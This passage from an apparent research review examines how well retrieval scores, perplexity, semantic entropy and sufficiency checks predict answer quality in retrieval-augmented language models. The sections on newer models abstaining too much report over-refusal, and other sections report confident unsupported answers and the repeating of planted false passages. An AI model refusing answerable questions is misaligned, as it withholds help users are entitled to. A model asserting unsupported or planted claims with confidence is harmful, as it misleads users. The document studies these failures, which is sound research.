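No single retrieval measure works best for all three retrievers, so a builder who changes the retriever would have to choose the measure again. For MonoT5, the spread of scores predicts in the wrong direction. Retrieval measures and answer perplexity predict about equally well. Combining them works clearly better than using either alone, so they evidently carry different information.

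The larger sets add *context perplexity*, which measures how unlikely the retrieved text is under the model, given the question. One retrieved passage about the NBA's most valuable player award said someone had won it "a record six times" but left out the name. The model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar without documents but answered wrongly when given this passage. Tian and colleagues expected context perplexity to detect such mismatches. It helped most with BM25, raising the correlation of the retrieval measures from 0.25 to 0.28.

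They also tried readability formulas, which count features such as long sentences and unfamiliar words, and a model trained to judge a document's general quality. Readability scores raised the correlation by about 0.01 for BM25 and not at all for E5. Text that is hard for people to read does not seem to be a particular problem for the model.

Gain was harder to predict than quality. The highest correlation for any retriever was 0.26, and answer perplexity alone reached only about 0.15. This makes sense because gain also depends on what the model would have answered from memory, which these predictors measure only indirectly.

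When Tian and colleagues increased the number of documents retrieved with E5 from two to ten, the predictors available before the model answered became weaker, while answer perplexity became steadily stronger. With ten documents, perplexity alone predicted almost as well as all the predictors combined. This may be because a larger set more often contains the right passage, so success depends more on whether the model uses it. If so, systems that pass many documents to the model would gain less from checking retrieval scores in advance.

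The best correlation, 0.40, is modest. Squared, it shows that the predictors account for about 16% of the variation in the ranking of answers. If half the answers were wrong, a correlation of 0.40 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.73, and one of 0.30 to about 0.67. Predictors this accurate could help a system decide which answers to check first, but they would be a poor basis for blocking answers.

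F1 is also calculated without reference to the documents, so a low score does not show that an answer lacks support in them. The prompt encouraged answers from memory by telling the model to use its "own knowledge and related context". The results come from one model and one set of short factual questions, so they provide little evidence about long answers, where a single unsupported detail may appear among many supported ones.

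### Coverage and ranking in legal questions

Retrieval measures might predict answers poorly because they estimate relevance badly, or because relevance itself matters less than expected. Kim and Lee (2025) could examine the second possibility in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?* because they had relevance labels for 1,039 questions that citizens had sent to South Korea's Ministry of Economy and Finance. They counted a law as relevant if the ministry's expert cited it in the official reply.

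Each system retrieved 200 passages of law, reranked them, and passed the top 20 to GPT-4o or to EXAONE-3.5, a Korean-language model from LG. Three retrievers, two rerankers and two models made 12 systems. GPT-4o compared each answer with the expert's. For each system, Kim and Lee fitted a logistic regression:

log [ P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0) ] = β₀ + β₁ · recall + β₂ · ranking quality

Recall is the share of the relevant laws that appear among the 200 passages. Ranking quality is measured by NDCG@20, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant laws near the top of the final 20. Y was one of three outcomes: whether the system reached the same conclusion as the expert, whether it matched both the conclusion and the reasoning, or whether it matched neither. Three outcomes for each of 12 systems give 36 coefficients for each predictor.

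Better ranking was associated with better answers in all 18 cases where its coefficient was statistically significant. The coefficient for recall was significant in only four cases, and in all four, higher recall was associated with worse answers. Kim and Lee conclude that retrieving more can overload the model.

Their design gives reasons to doubt that explanation. Every system passed only 20 passages to the model, so a relevant law ranked 150th raised recall but never reached the model. Because the regression also holds ranking quality fixed, the recall coefficient largely reflects relevant laws that the reranker failed to move up. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 36 tests, and these tests overlap, so four significant results are weak evidence of harm.

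The ranking result is more convincing, although the odds ratios can mislead. In one GPT-4o system, the odds of matching the expert's conclusion and reasoning were 5.16 times higher with a perfect ranking than with the worst possible one. Average ranking quality was only between 0.14 and 0.23, and an increase of 0.1 would multiply the odds by about 1.2. Agreement with an expert is again a different outcome from support in the documents. For about half of the questions, the search found no relevant law among the 200 passages, so a model could match the expert only by using other laws or its stored knowledge.

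### Measuring confidence with repeated answers

Perplexity describes a single answer. Several other measures describe how much a model's answers vary when it is given the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The idea is that the model will keep giving the same answer if it has a firm basis for it, and different answers otherwise.

*Length-normalised entropy* averages the uncertainty per token over B sampled answers, where answer b has N_b tokens:

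entropy ≈ −(1/B) Σ (1/N_b) ln P(answer b | prompt)

Dividing by length has the same purpose as in perplexity. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is not always true.

*Self-consistency* measures need only the text of the answers. If seven of ten sampled answers give the Eiffel Tower's height as 330 metres and three give 324, the most common answer has a share of 0.7. Some measures instead compare the answers in pairs. If a pair scores 1 when the answers agree and 0 when they do not, the average over all 100 ordered pairs, including each answer paired with itself, is (49 + 9)/100 = 0.58, and the disagreement score is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42.

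*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, measures a model's uncertainty after grouping answers that have the same meaning. For example, if a model is asked for the capital of France, it might reply "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The ordinary entropy, −Σ p ln p, is 0.94. Semantic entropy is only 0.33, because the first two replies mean the same thing and are counted as one answer with a probability of 0.9. The software groups two answers if an entailment model finds that each follows from the other. This grouping was correct in more than 92% of 300 hand-labelled cases.

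Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. With ten sampled answers per question, semantic entropy predicted incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for length-normalised entropy. But the models answered without documents, and papers disagree about how well such measures work when the answers come from retrieved text.

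Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Semantic entropy does not help when a model makes the same mistake every time.

### Why a model can be confident without support

These confidence measures are based on a model's token probabilities or the agreement among its answers, so they don't measure whether the documents support an answer. If a model overrides or misreads a document in the same way every time, it may give each token a high probability and produce ten answers that agree. Perplexity would then be low and semantic entropy zero, even though all ten answers would be unsupported.

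Confident errors are common even when a model knows the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that models reliably answered correctly and added an introduction that might throw the model off, such as one in the voice of a child who wants help with a school project. For each model and measure of certainty, they found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had a certainty above that threshold. Instruction-tuned models, which RAG systems normally use, were more confident in their errors than the base versions. For one base model, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of its instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

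*HACK* (2025) reports even more confident errors when the model samples answers with less randomness. This is partly because less randomness makes any set of answers more alike.

Another difficulty is that retrieved documents make models more confident even when the documents are irrelevant. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) compared the confidence of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with and without documents. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, Llama-2's average disagreement score (lower means more confident) was 0.52 without documents, 0.32 with irrelevant documents and 0.05 with relevant ones. Mistral's scores were 0.48, 0.05 and 0.03, so irrelevant documents had nearly the same effect as relevant ones. Some of the drop may come from abstentions, because a trained refusal such as "I don't know" has low entropy,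 just like a confident correct answer (*Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, 2026).

Soudani and colleagues also say that a good uncertainty measure should rise when a model keeps an answer that trustworthy documents contradict, but they found the opposite. When Llama-2 gave the same wrong answer with and without documents from BM25, its average disagreement score fell from 0.29 without them to 0.10 with them. When it switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the score fell from 0.32 to 0.13. Right answers that stayed the same ended even lower, at 0.05, so the measure still partly separated right answers from wrong ones. But a threshold chosen without documents would miss most of the errors.

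They then corrected the uncertainty scores with a support check:

corrected uncertainty = (1.20 − 0.05a − 0.05b − 0.90c) × uncertainty

Here *a* is how well the answers given with and without documents agree, *b* is how well the documents support the answer given without them, and *c* is how well they support the final answer. All three run from 0 to 1, and *b* and *c* come from MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model. The formula multiplies the uncertainty by 0.2 if all three are 1, and by 1.2 if all three are 0. It puts nearly all the weight on *c*, the only term that directly measures support for the answer the user sees.

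For Llama-2 with a dense retriever, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for predicting incorrect answers from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA, from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions and from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA. Soudani and colleagues chose the weights on separate questions from the same datasets, so other data might need different weights. Still, the size of the improvement suggests that comparison with the documents can add information that confidence measures lack.

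Newer models also tend to become more confident when given documents, though less uniformly. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) covers Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen3 on questions they could answer correctly with or without them. Relevant documents significantly raised the average log-probability of the answer in seven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but in none of the three that used Natural Questions.

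A model's stated certainty can be just as unhelpful. In *I Don't Know* (2026), a RAG system built on a GPT model answered 22 of 30 questions without expressing doubt when it had relevant documents, and 19 of 30 when the documents were incomplete. A version built on a Mistral model showed a larger difference, with 19 confident answers in the first case and 8 in the second. Adding a step in which the system assesses its certainty cut the GPT version's confident answers to 6 with incomplete documents, but also to 12 with relevant ones. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) estimates confidence in the output and the sufficiency of the documents separately.

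### Predicting the gain from retrieval

If a system could predict when documents will not help, it could skip retrieval or ignore the results. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *RAG Performance Prediction for Question Answering*, compared methods for predicting how much retrieved documents improve an answer, using two models of 8 and 10 billion parameters, two retrievers and three datasets. They defined this gain as the logarithm of the ratio of answer quality with documents to answer quality without them, and measured quality by similarity in meaning to the reference answer.

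| What the predictor uses | Typical correlation with gain |
|---|---|
| Question and word statistics for the collection | 0 to 0.1 |
| Retrieval scores | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Question and document text, with training | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Drop in the model's uncertainty with documents | About 0 to 0.56 |
| Question, documents and both answers, with training | 0.45 to 0.89 |

The predictors that use only the question, such as how rare its words are in the collection, were almost useless for predicting whether retrieval would improve the answer. Retrieval scores were slightly better. Dado and colleagues trained a BERT-style language model on 24,000 questions, with the question and five retrieved passages as input, and it did much better than any formula based on scores.

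The drop in uncertainty is how much less uncertain the least certain token is in the answer with documents than in the answer without them. Dado and colleagues describe it as a strong signal, but its strength depended on how they measured quality. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was between 0.34 and 0.55 under one measure and close to zero on two of the three datasets under another.

The highest figure, 0.89, comes from a trained predictor whose input also includes the answers written with and without documents. Its task is easier than the others' because the gain is zero by definition when the two answers are the same, and detecting a match doesn't require judging whether the answers are right. Two identical unsupported answers would also have a gain of zero, so an accurate prediction of gain doesn't show that the answer is supported. This predictor also can't be used to skip retrieval,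 since the system must search and write both answers before it can run.

The 0.89 from Dado and colleagues is also not directly comparable with the 0.40 from Tian and colleagues. Dado and colleagues report Pearson correlations, which measure how closely predictions follow a straight line, while Tian and colleagues report rank correlations, and the prediction targets also differ. Comparisons within each study are fairer, and in both, predictions improved considerably when the predictor could use the generated answer.

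### Systems that search repeatedly

Many newer systems use agentic retrieval, in which the model can search several times before it answers. The model writes a query, reads the results, reasons about them and decides whether to search again. This gives the system several chances to judge whether its answer is good enough.

Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied two agentic systems, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, on questions that require several facts. They made the model stop after every search and give its best answer so far, to measure the quality of each intermediate answer and the gain from each search. Most searches did not change the quality of the answer. Usually one search, often an early one, accounted for the change, and when an early search made the answer worse, later searches seldom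 corrected it.

The predictors used retrieval measures, the similarity between successive results and between successive pieces of reasoning, and small models trained on the text. For Search-R1, the best combination of predictors had a Pearson correlation of 0.44 with answer quality and 0.32 with the gain from a search. The figures for R1-Searcher were 0.40 and 0.32. As with a single search, gain was harder to predict than quality.

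Confidence was a much less dependable signal. The length-normalised probability of the intermediate answer correlated with the answer's quality at about 0.35 for Search-R1 but only about 0.10 for R1-Searcher. Both systems use the same 7-billion-parameter base model and differ mainly in their search training, so a confidence threshold that works for one system may not work for another.

The predictions were good enough to save some searches. Tian and colleagues stopped Search-R1 when the predicted quality was high and the latest search seemed to have helped. If the predictions later worsened, they went back to an earlier answer. This cut the average number of searches from 3.21 to 2.86, about 11%, and kept 97.6% of the answer quality. A slightly more cautious setting kept 98.5% with 0.06 more searches per question. Stopping early does little harm when more searching would not have changed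 the answer, so prediction errors matter far less here than they would if the same predictions were used to decide which answers users could trust.

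## Experiments on what the retrieved documents contain

Retrieval scores leave most of the variation in answer quality unexplained. Other researchers have examined whether the retrieved text contains the answer and what else it contains. Some also edit the text and compare the answers before and after, which gives better evidence of causation than a correlation does.

### Sufficient context

Much of this work starts from a definition in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A question and its documents have sufficient context if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the documents. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born. Documents are insufficient if their information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

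Retrieved text can be sufficient to answer a question even if the facts are spread over several passages, as long as the model does not have to invent a link between them. A passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born, but it becomes sufficient if the text also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The text must also resolve ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali takes the train from Paris to Marseille does.

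The definition requires only that some definite answer follows from the documents, so a checker can apply it to a live question with no reference answer. Sufficient documents can also be wrong. For example, the 2019 guidebook page that gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 324 metres is sufficient context for a question about the height.

Joren and colleagues wanted to label questions in bulk, so they tested automatic raters on 115 deliberately difficult examples that people had labelled. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled 93.0% correctly with one worked example in its prompt and 87.0% without it. Searching the documents for the reference answer labelled 80.9% correctly, but requires having that answer. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the best rater's accuracy is about 87% to 96%. The researchers then used the best rater on 1,452 questions from three datasets, where a 7% error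 rate would mean about 100 wrong labels.

When the retrieved documents contained enough information to answer the question, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered most questions correctly, and their failures were usually wrong answers rather than abstentions. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, made many more errors. When the documents didn't contain enough information, all the models abstained more often and were also wrong more often.

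The larger models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the documents were insufficient. Joren and colleagues think this is mainly because the models had learned the answers in training. In other cases, a model could guess between two options or supply one missing link from memory. For example, the documents for one question listed actresses but left out their roles in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. Apart from the rater's mistakes, nearly all of these answers are correct but unsupported by the documents. The study counts these answers as successes because it calls only incorrect answers hallucinations.

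Adding documents also made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is intended, since the documents answer some of the questions. But on MuSiQue, a multi-hop question dataset where 55.4% of the document sets were insufficient, the models with documents answered wrongly more often than they abstained.

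### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Abstaining whenever the documents are insufficient would discard all the answers that the models got right from memory. Joren and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression on two signals:

log [ P(incorrect) / P(correct) ] = β₀ + β₁ · confidence + β₂ · sufficiency

Sufficiency is scored as 1 or 0. Confidence is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. The system abstains when the predicted risk is above a threshold, which the builder can adjust so that the system answers more questions or makes fewer errors. A smaller rater was used to save computation. It judged the documents in pieces of 1,600 tokens and called them sufficient if any one piece was. This rule can miss answers whose parts lie in different pieces.

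Combining sufficiency with confidence raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10% compared with confidence alone. The gain passed 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, another multi-hop dataset, when the system answered only the safest questions. The same model gained nothing on MuSiQue, where sufficiency had a weight of zero in the regression. The model was right on only 18.4% of those questions, so confidence alone identified most of the errors.

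The method aims for correct answers, including correct guesses from memory. A builder who wants only supported answers has less reason to keep those guesses and could abstain whenever the documents are insufficient. How well this works would then depend on the rater's mistakes. *S2G-RAG* (2026) uses a newer sufficiency judge to decide whether to search again. On HotpotQA, the judge had a false-positive rate of only 6.44%, but it rejected 31.60% of the sufficient sets, so a system that abstained whenever the judge rejected a set would leave those questions unanswered even though the documents could answer them.

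### Newer models may abstain too much

The models that Joren and colleagues tested are several generations old, and at least some newer ones react to poor documents in the opposite way. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* gives results for Gemma 3 27B, a 2025 model, on trivia questions with a single document. In that paper, a random document is one retrieved for a different question.

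| Document | Questions the model can answer alone: correct / incorrect / abstained | Other questions: correct / incorrect / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4% / 6.5% / 3.1% | 65.2% / 27.8% / 7.0% |
| Distractor | 8.5% / 29.7% / 61.8% | 0.7% / 25.1% / 74.2% |
| Random | 1.7% / 0.7% / 97.6% | 0% / 1.9% / 98.1% |

When given a random document, the model almost always abstained, even on questions it could answer without one. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also describes excessive refusal as a problem in retrieval-augmented models. Fine-tuning reduced it, but better refusal did not necessarily improve calibration or accuracy.

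A system that should answer only from its documents is right to abstain when given a random one. Distractors are more serious because retrieval routinely returns them. They led Gemma 3 to a wrong answer on more than a quarter of the questions. Even with relevant documents, the model was wrong on 27.8% of the questions it could not answer without them.

### Degrees of sufficiency

A yes-or-no label treats documents with two of three required facts the same as documents with none. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, instead measure sufficiency by how often a particular model succeeds. They give the model a question with some subset of the evidence, sample ten answers, and record the share that are correct. They then train the model to predict this share before it answers, using its scores ℓ for two possible replies, A (answer now) and S (seek more information):

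confidence = e^(ℓ_A) / (e^(ℓ_A) + e^(ℓ_S))

One case is a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Only a biopsy confirms it. The model is Qwen3.5-9B.

| Evidence in the prompt | Share of answers correct | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History, physical examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
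| History, X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray, biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Before training, the model was almost certain in every case. On MuSiQue questions that need a chain of three paragraphs, its confidence before training rose with each of these paragraphs it was given. With only the first two, its confidence averaged 0.71, although just 6% of its answers were correct. Training lowered this average to 0.16. Every prompt had three paragraphs, with distractors replacing any that were missing, so the model could not detect a missing paragraph by counting.

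Training raised the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers on MuSiQue from 0.74–0.78 to 0.79–0.83 across four models, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8-27B. Training only on complete sets of evidence worked less well, so including incomplete sets apparently helped. An estimator built on Qwen3.8-27B also predicted Kimi K2.6's success about as well as Kimi's own trained estimator did, so the estimator need not be built on the model that answers.

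The test sets contain only 60 to 80 problems each. The definition also differs from that of Joren and colleagues in a way that matters more for unsupported answers, because a page counts as sufficient if the model succeeds with it, even by relying on memory. For a question about the Eiffel Tower's height, a page on ticket prices is sufficient for a model that remembers the height. A high score therefore predicts a correct answer, which may not come from the documents.

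### Documents that answer too broadly

Retrieved text can be accurate and relevant but less specific than the question. For example, a user may ask which disease the drug lovastatin treats, and the system may retrieve a page that mentions only hyperlipidemia when the expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested the effect of such text using multiple-choice questions about drugs, with five related diseases and "Not enough information to tell" as the options.

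With pages that mentioned neither the disease nor its broader family, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions. With pages that named only the family, it abstained on 55.3%. OLMo 2 7B fell from 45.0% to 18.1% and Granite 3.1 8B from 75.0% to 43.3%. These groups contain different questions, so Rayeed and colleagues also compared each question with itself, with and without the page:

Δ = average change in abstention with family-only pages − average change with uninformative pages

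For the three models together, Δ was −13.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −20.3 to −7.5. About half of the additional answers were wrong.

An editing experiment gives stronger evidence. It used two versions of each of 130 pages that named the exact disease. One version replaced the disease's name with that of its family, and the other deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. The abstention rate was 17.4 percentage points lower with the family name than with the sentences deleted, and the rate of wrong answers was 5.1 points higher. When the experiment was repeated with questions about which species eat, infest or pollinate others, the difference in abstention was 27.7 points.

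Confidence identified bad guesses poorly on family-only pages, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 to 0.87 on pages with the exact name. An instruction to abstain when the page gives only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on those pages, but it also raised abstention by nearly as much on uninformative pages and by 9.1 points on pages that contained the answer.

The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the danger, because it doesn't offer the family as an answer. When the models answered 120 similar questions without options, 17.5% to 45.0% of their answers on family-only pages gave only the family. Such an answer is less specific than the question requires, but the page supports it. The models were small and fairly old. Moving from 7 to 14 billion parameters did not help, but nobody has repeated the experiment on a leading model.

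### Questions the documents only partly cover

Users often ask several things at once, and the retrieved documents may cover only some of them. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote five three-part questions on subjects such as visas and university admission, and paired each with six sets of reference material that covered different parts of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each of the 30 cases five times.

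When the prompt only supplied the material, Claude Haiku made an unsupported claim about 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama about 90%. Adding an instruction to answer only from the material and to identify any part it did not cover cut these rates to 0% and 6%, but the smaller model then withheld 7% of the answers it should have given. When the material does not cover a point, whether a model makes an unsupported claim evidently depends mostly on the instruction, as it did in Hintsanen's tests of abstention.

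Most of the remaining errors were exaggerations. The documents said that many job sites prohibit bots, but when asked whether a bot was allowed, the model gave an unqualified "no". The model also turned "Most programmes require 6.5" into a general requirement of 6.5. Checking whether the documents cover the question would not predict these errors, because the documents do cover it.

The measured rate of added claims depends on the judge. As judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 found added claims in 2% of its own covered parts and 8% of Llama's, even with the instruction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers. The study is a pilot by one person, who also found this verdict hard to apply by hand, so the figures are less reliable than the pattern they show.

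### Tracing an answer part by part

If a question has several parts, researchers can also test where the information for each part comes from. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, split 1,500 medical questions into 11,007 smaller questions, which they call facets. They retrieved five passages for each facet and had three models answer it in three modes:

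- *strict*, using only the passages, with a set reply if they do not clearly support an answer;
- *soft*, using the passages and general knowledge;
- *no documents*.

They then compared the results to assign each facet to one of five categories. "Failure" means retrieval found nothing relevant and the strict mode gave no answer. "Overridden" means retrieval found relevant passages and the strict mode failed, but the soft or no-document mode succeeded. "Misalignment" means the passages are on topic but contradict or fail to support the answer. "Helpful" means the model was wrong without documents but right in strict mode. "Robust" means it was right in all three modes.

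| Category | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 20.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 7.0% |
| Overridden | 12.5% | 34.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% |
| Misalignment | 22.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| Helpful | 9.6% | 51.6% | 53.1% | 38.1% |
| Robust | 35.1% | 13.7% | 8.3% | 19.0% |

Elchafei and colleagues conclude that models ignore relevant evidence four times as often as retrieval fails to find any. On HotpotQA they report a larger gap, 42.3% against 5.8%.

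The categories do not justify this conclusion. A model that refuses in strict mode and answers correctly from memory may be ignoring good evidence, but it would do the same if the passages lacked the answer, and then refusing would be correct. The soft prompt also explicitly permits general knowledge, so a model that answers from memory is following instructions.

The worked example in the paper fits this second explanation. The question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game, later won the Heisman Trophy. All the strict answers were refusals, but the model correctly named Billy Vessels without documents. The researchers labelled both facets "overridden" because the passages had high similarity scores. However, their entailment check found almost no support for the answers in any passage, and they justified one of the labels by saying the evidence was insufficient.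 One facet, "Did Billy Vessels win the Heisman Trophy?", also contains the final answer, which makes success without documents more likely.

The "failure" rate ranges from 0.1% to 20.6% across the three models, although all three answered the same facets and the retriever did not depend on the model. If the label measured whether retrieval had found anything relevant, the rates should be about the same, so it must depend heavily on how the models respond.

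If the passages were inadequate for all the "overridden" facets, which make up 28.4% of the medical data, the share of retrieval problems would rise from 7.0% to 35.4%. A person or a separate rater could judge whether the passages for each facet were sufficient, which would show where in that range the true figure lies. Without those judgments, the 28.4% is best read as the share of facets for which the models did better with stored knowledge than with the passages alone.

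### Adding a distractor

A cleaner way to find causes is to start with a document that contains the answer and change one thing. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, added a single passage without the answer. They first measured how distracting each such passage is when a model sees it alone and may reply "NO-RESPONSE":

distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

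A passage scoring above 0.8 counts as a hard distractor, and one scoring below 0.2 counts as a weak distractor. The researchers placed one of each kind beside the correct passage for questions from Natural Questions.

| Passages in the prompt | Accuracy, Llama-3.2-3B | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | 82.6% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Correct passage and a weak distractor | 79.4% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
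| Correct passage and a hard distractor | 71.5% | 73.9% | 75.2% |

A hard distractor cut accuracy by about 6 to 11 points across all seven models tested. The larger Llama models lost less, but the 70B model still lost 5.9 points. In one example, the correct passage identified *Honeysuckle Rose* as the film with the song "On the Road Again". The distractor mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* only as a popular misconception, but Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer.

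Passages that distracted one model tended to distract the others, so the measure could work as a predictor across models. It requires only the probability that the model refuses to answer, so no answer has to be generated. But it is valid only if the passage is irrelevant, which Amiraz and colleagues checked using the reference answers. A live system would first have to identify which passages lack the answer.

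Better retrieval can make distractors more harmful. Among irrelevant passages, the highest-ranked ones had the strongest distracting effect, and adding a reranker increased this effect near the top of the list. An irrelevant passage that resembles the question closely enough to rank highly is also more likely to mislead the model. This helps explain why a high retrieval score is weak evidence of a good answer.

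Amiraz and colleagues also trained models to resist distractors. For questions without a relevant passage, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 12.8% to 32.0%. Most of the additional correct answers must come from the model's stored knowledge, so the passages don't support them. This training could therefore make a system less faithful if it is supposed to answer only from its documents.

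It is unclear whether a distractor beside a good passage harms newer models as much as older ones. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* reports that a relevant document largely limits the effect of three unhelpful ones on the model's hidden states, which suggests that the harm may be smaller.

### The number and order of documents

Retrieving more documents raises the chance that one contains the answer, but also brings in more distractors. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that answers do not steadily improve as retrieval improves, and suggests that more evidence can make it harder for the model to write the answer.

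The weak distractors tested by Amiraz and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much one more document lowers accuracy when its content does little harm. Accuracy fell by 3.2 to 5.4 points for the three models with 3 billion parameters, but by only 0.5 to 2.6 points for the four larger ones. For capable models, the content of an additional passage seems to matter more than its presence. However, this result for one added passage may not extend to dozens.

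Retrieving more text has a limited benefit. Joren and colleagues cut the retrieved text to 2,000, 6,000 or 10,000 tokens and rated whether each version was sufficient to answer the question. In the datasets they tested, the share of questions with sufficient text rose modestly between 2,000 and 6,000 tokens and hardly at all between 6,000 and 10,000.

The best-known experiment on document position is *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023). They moved the document containing the answer through a long list and found that models used it best at the beginning or end. In the worst case, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. Later researchers have mostly tried to cancel out the effect. Amiraz and colleagues averaged results over both orders of their two passages, and Li and colleagues shuffled their paragraphs. These designs make the researchers' other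 results more reliable, but don't measure how much position matters for newer models.

### Contradictions and false documents

An instruction to abstain works well when the documents lack the answer but much less well when one of them is false. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the same questions with supportive, degraded, missing and misleading evidence. For the misleading condition, Setiawan edited the passage containing the correct answer to support a wrong one, then placed it among other retrieved passages.

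When explicitly instructed to abstain, the models did so reliably if the evidence was missing, but they still answered 41.6% of the questions that came with a misleading passage. They repeated the planted error in 63% of those answers, or about 26% of all the questions with a misleading passage. These answers are wrong but supported by a retrieved passage. Checking whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question would not reliably catch them, because a false passage can contain enough.

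Having the model check for conflicts cut the rate of answers from 41.6% to 13.3%, but also discarded many correct ones. An entailment model kept more of the correct answers. It failed when the model's stored knowledge agreed with the false passage, because there was no conflict to detect.

This does not test contradiction alone, because the other passages may not have contained the right answer. Hintsanen's ten contradictory cases come closer to doing so, and in those cases an instruction stopped GPT-4o-mini from choosing a side. The results may differ because the models differ in ability or because an open contradiction is easier to detect than one altered passage. *BLUFF-1000*, a benchmark covering seven models, reports that RAG systems often don't express less certainty as the evidence gets worse.

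### Conflict with stored knowledge

An experimenter can measure how often a model's memory overrides a document by changing one fact in an otherwise adequate passage and counting how often the model still gives the original answer. Setiawan's edit is close to this design. In that test, 37% of answers did not repeat the planted error (about 15% of all the questions). This is an upper limit on how often memory overrode the document, since some of those answers may have come from the other passages.

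Conflicting documents also often displace a model's correct knowledge, as misleading ones did for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. In a similar case from Elchafei and colleagues, GPT-4o mini was asked about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier. It correctly answered "Serb" without documents, but answered "Bosnian" when it was given passages and allowed to use general knowledge as well.

Instruction tuning probably makes a model rely more on the retrieved documents and less on its own knowledge. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* reports that, with a distractor in the prompt, the base version of Gemma 3 27B correctly answered 79.5% of the questions it could answer without documents, compared with 8.5% for the instruction-tuned version, which mostly abstained. Because the documents in this test were unhelpful, the result does not establish how often a tuned model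 overrides a clear and relevant document.

### Whether retrieval or use of the documents causes more errors

Recent papers disagree about where most errors arise. Elchafei and colleagues consider the main problem to be how models use evidence. *TaSR-RAG* (2026) likewise places 64.5% of failures after retrieval and reranking, but it examines only cases where retrieval had already found the evidence, so the figure does not measure how often retrieval fails.

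*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) argues the opposite, based on 13 models. Similarity search is more reliable at finding some relevant passage than at finding all the passages a question needs. Splitting documents into pieces can also remove information about which document a passage came from. However, many of the resulting failures are refusals, so this finding is less informative about unsupported answers. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) combines more than 150 papers and attributes 40.9% of failures to retrieval, 30.9% to generation, and 8.1% specifically to stored knowledge overriding the retrieved text. These combined figures are meaningful only if the papers defined the categories similarly.

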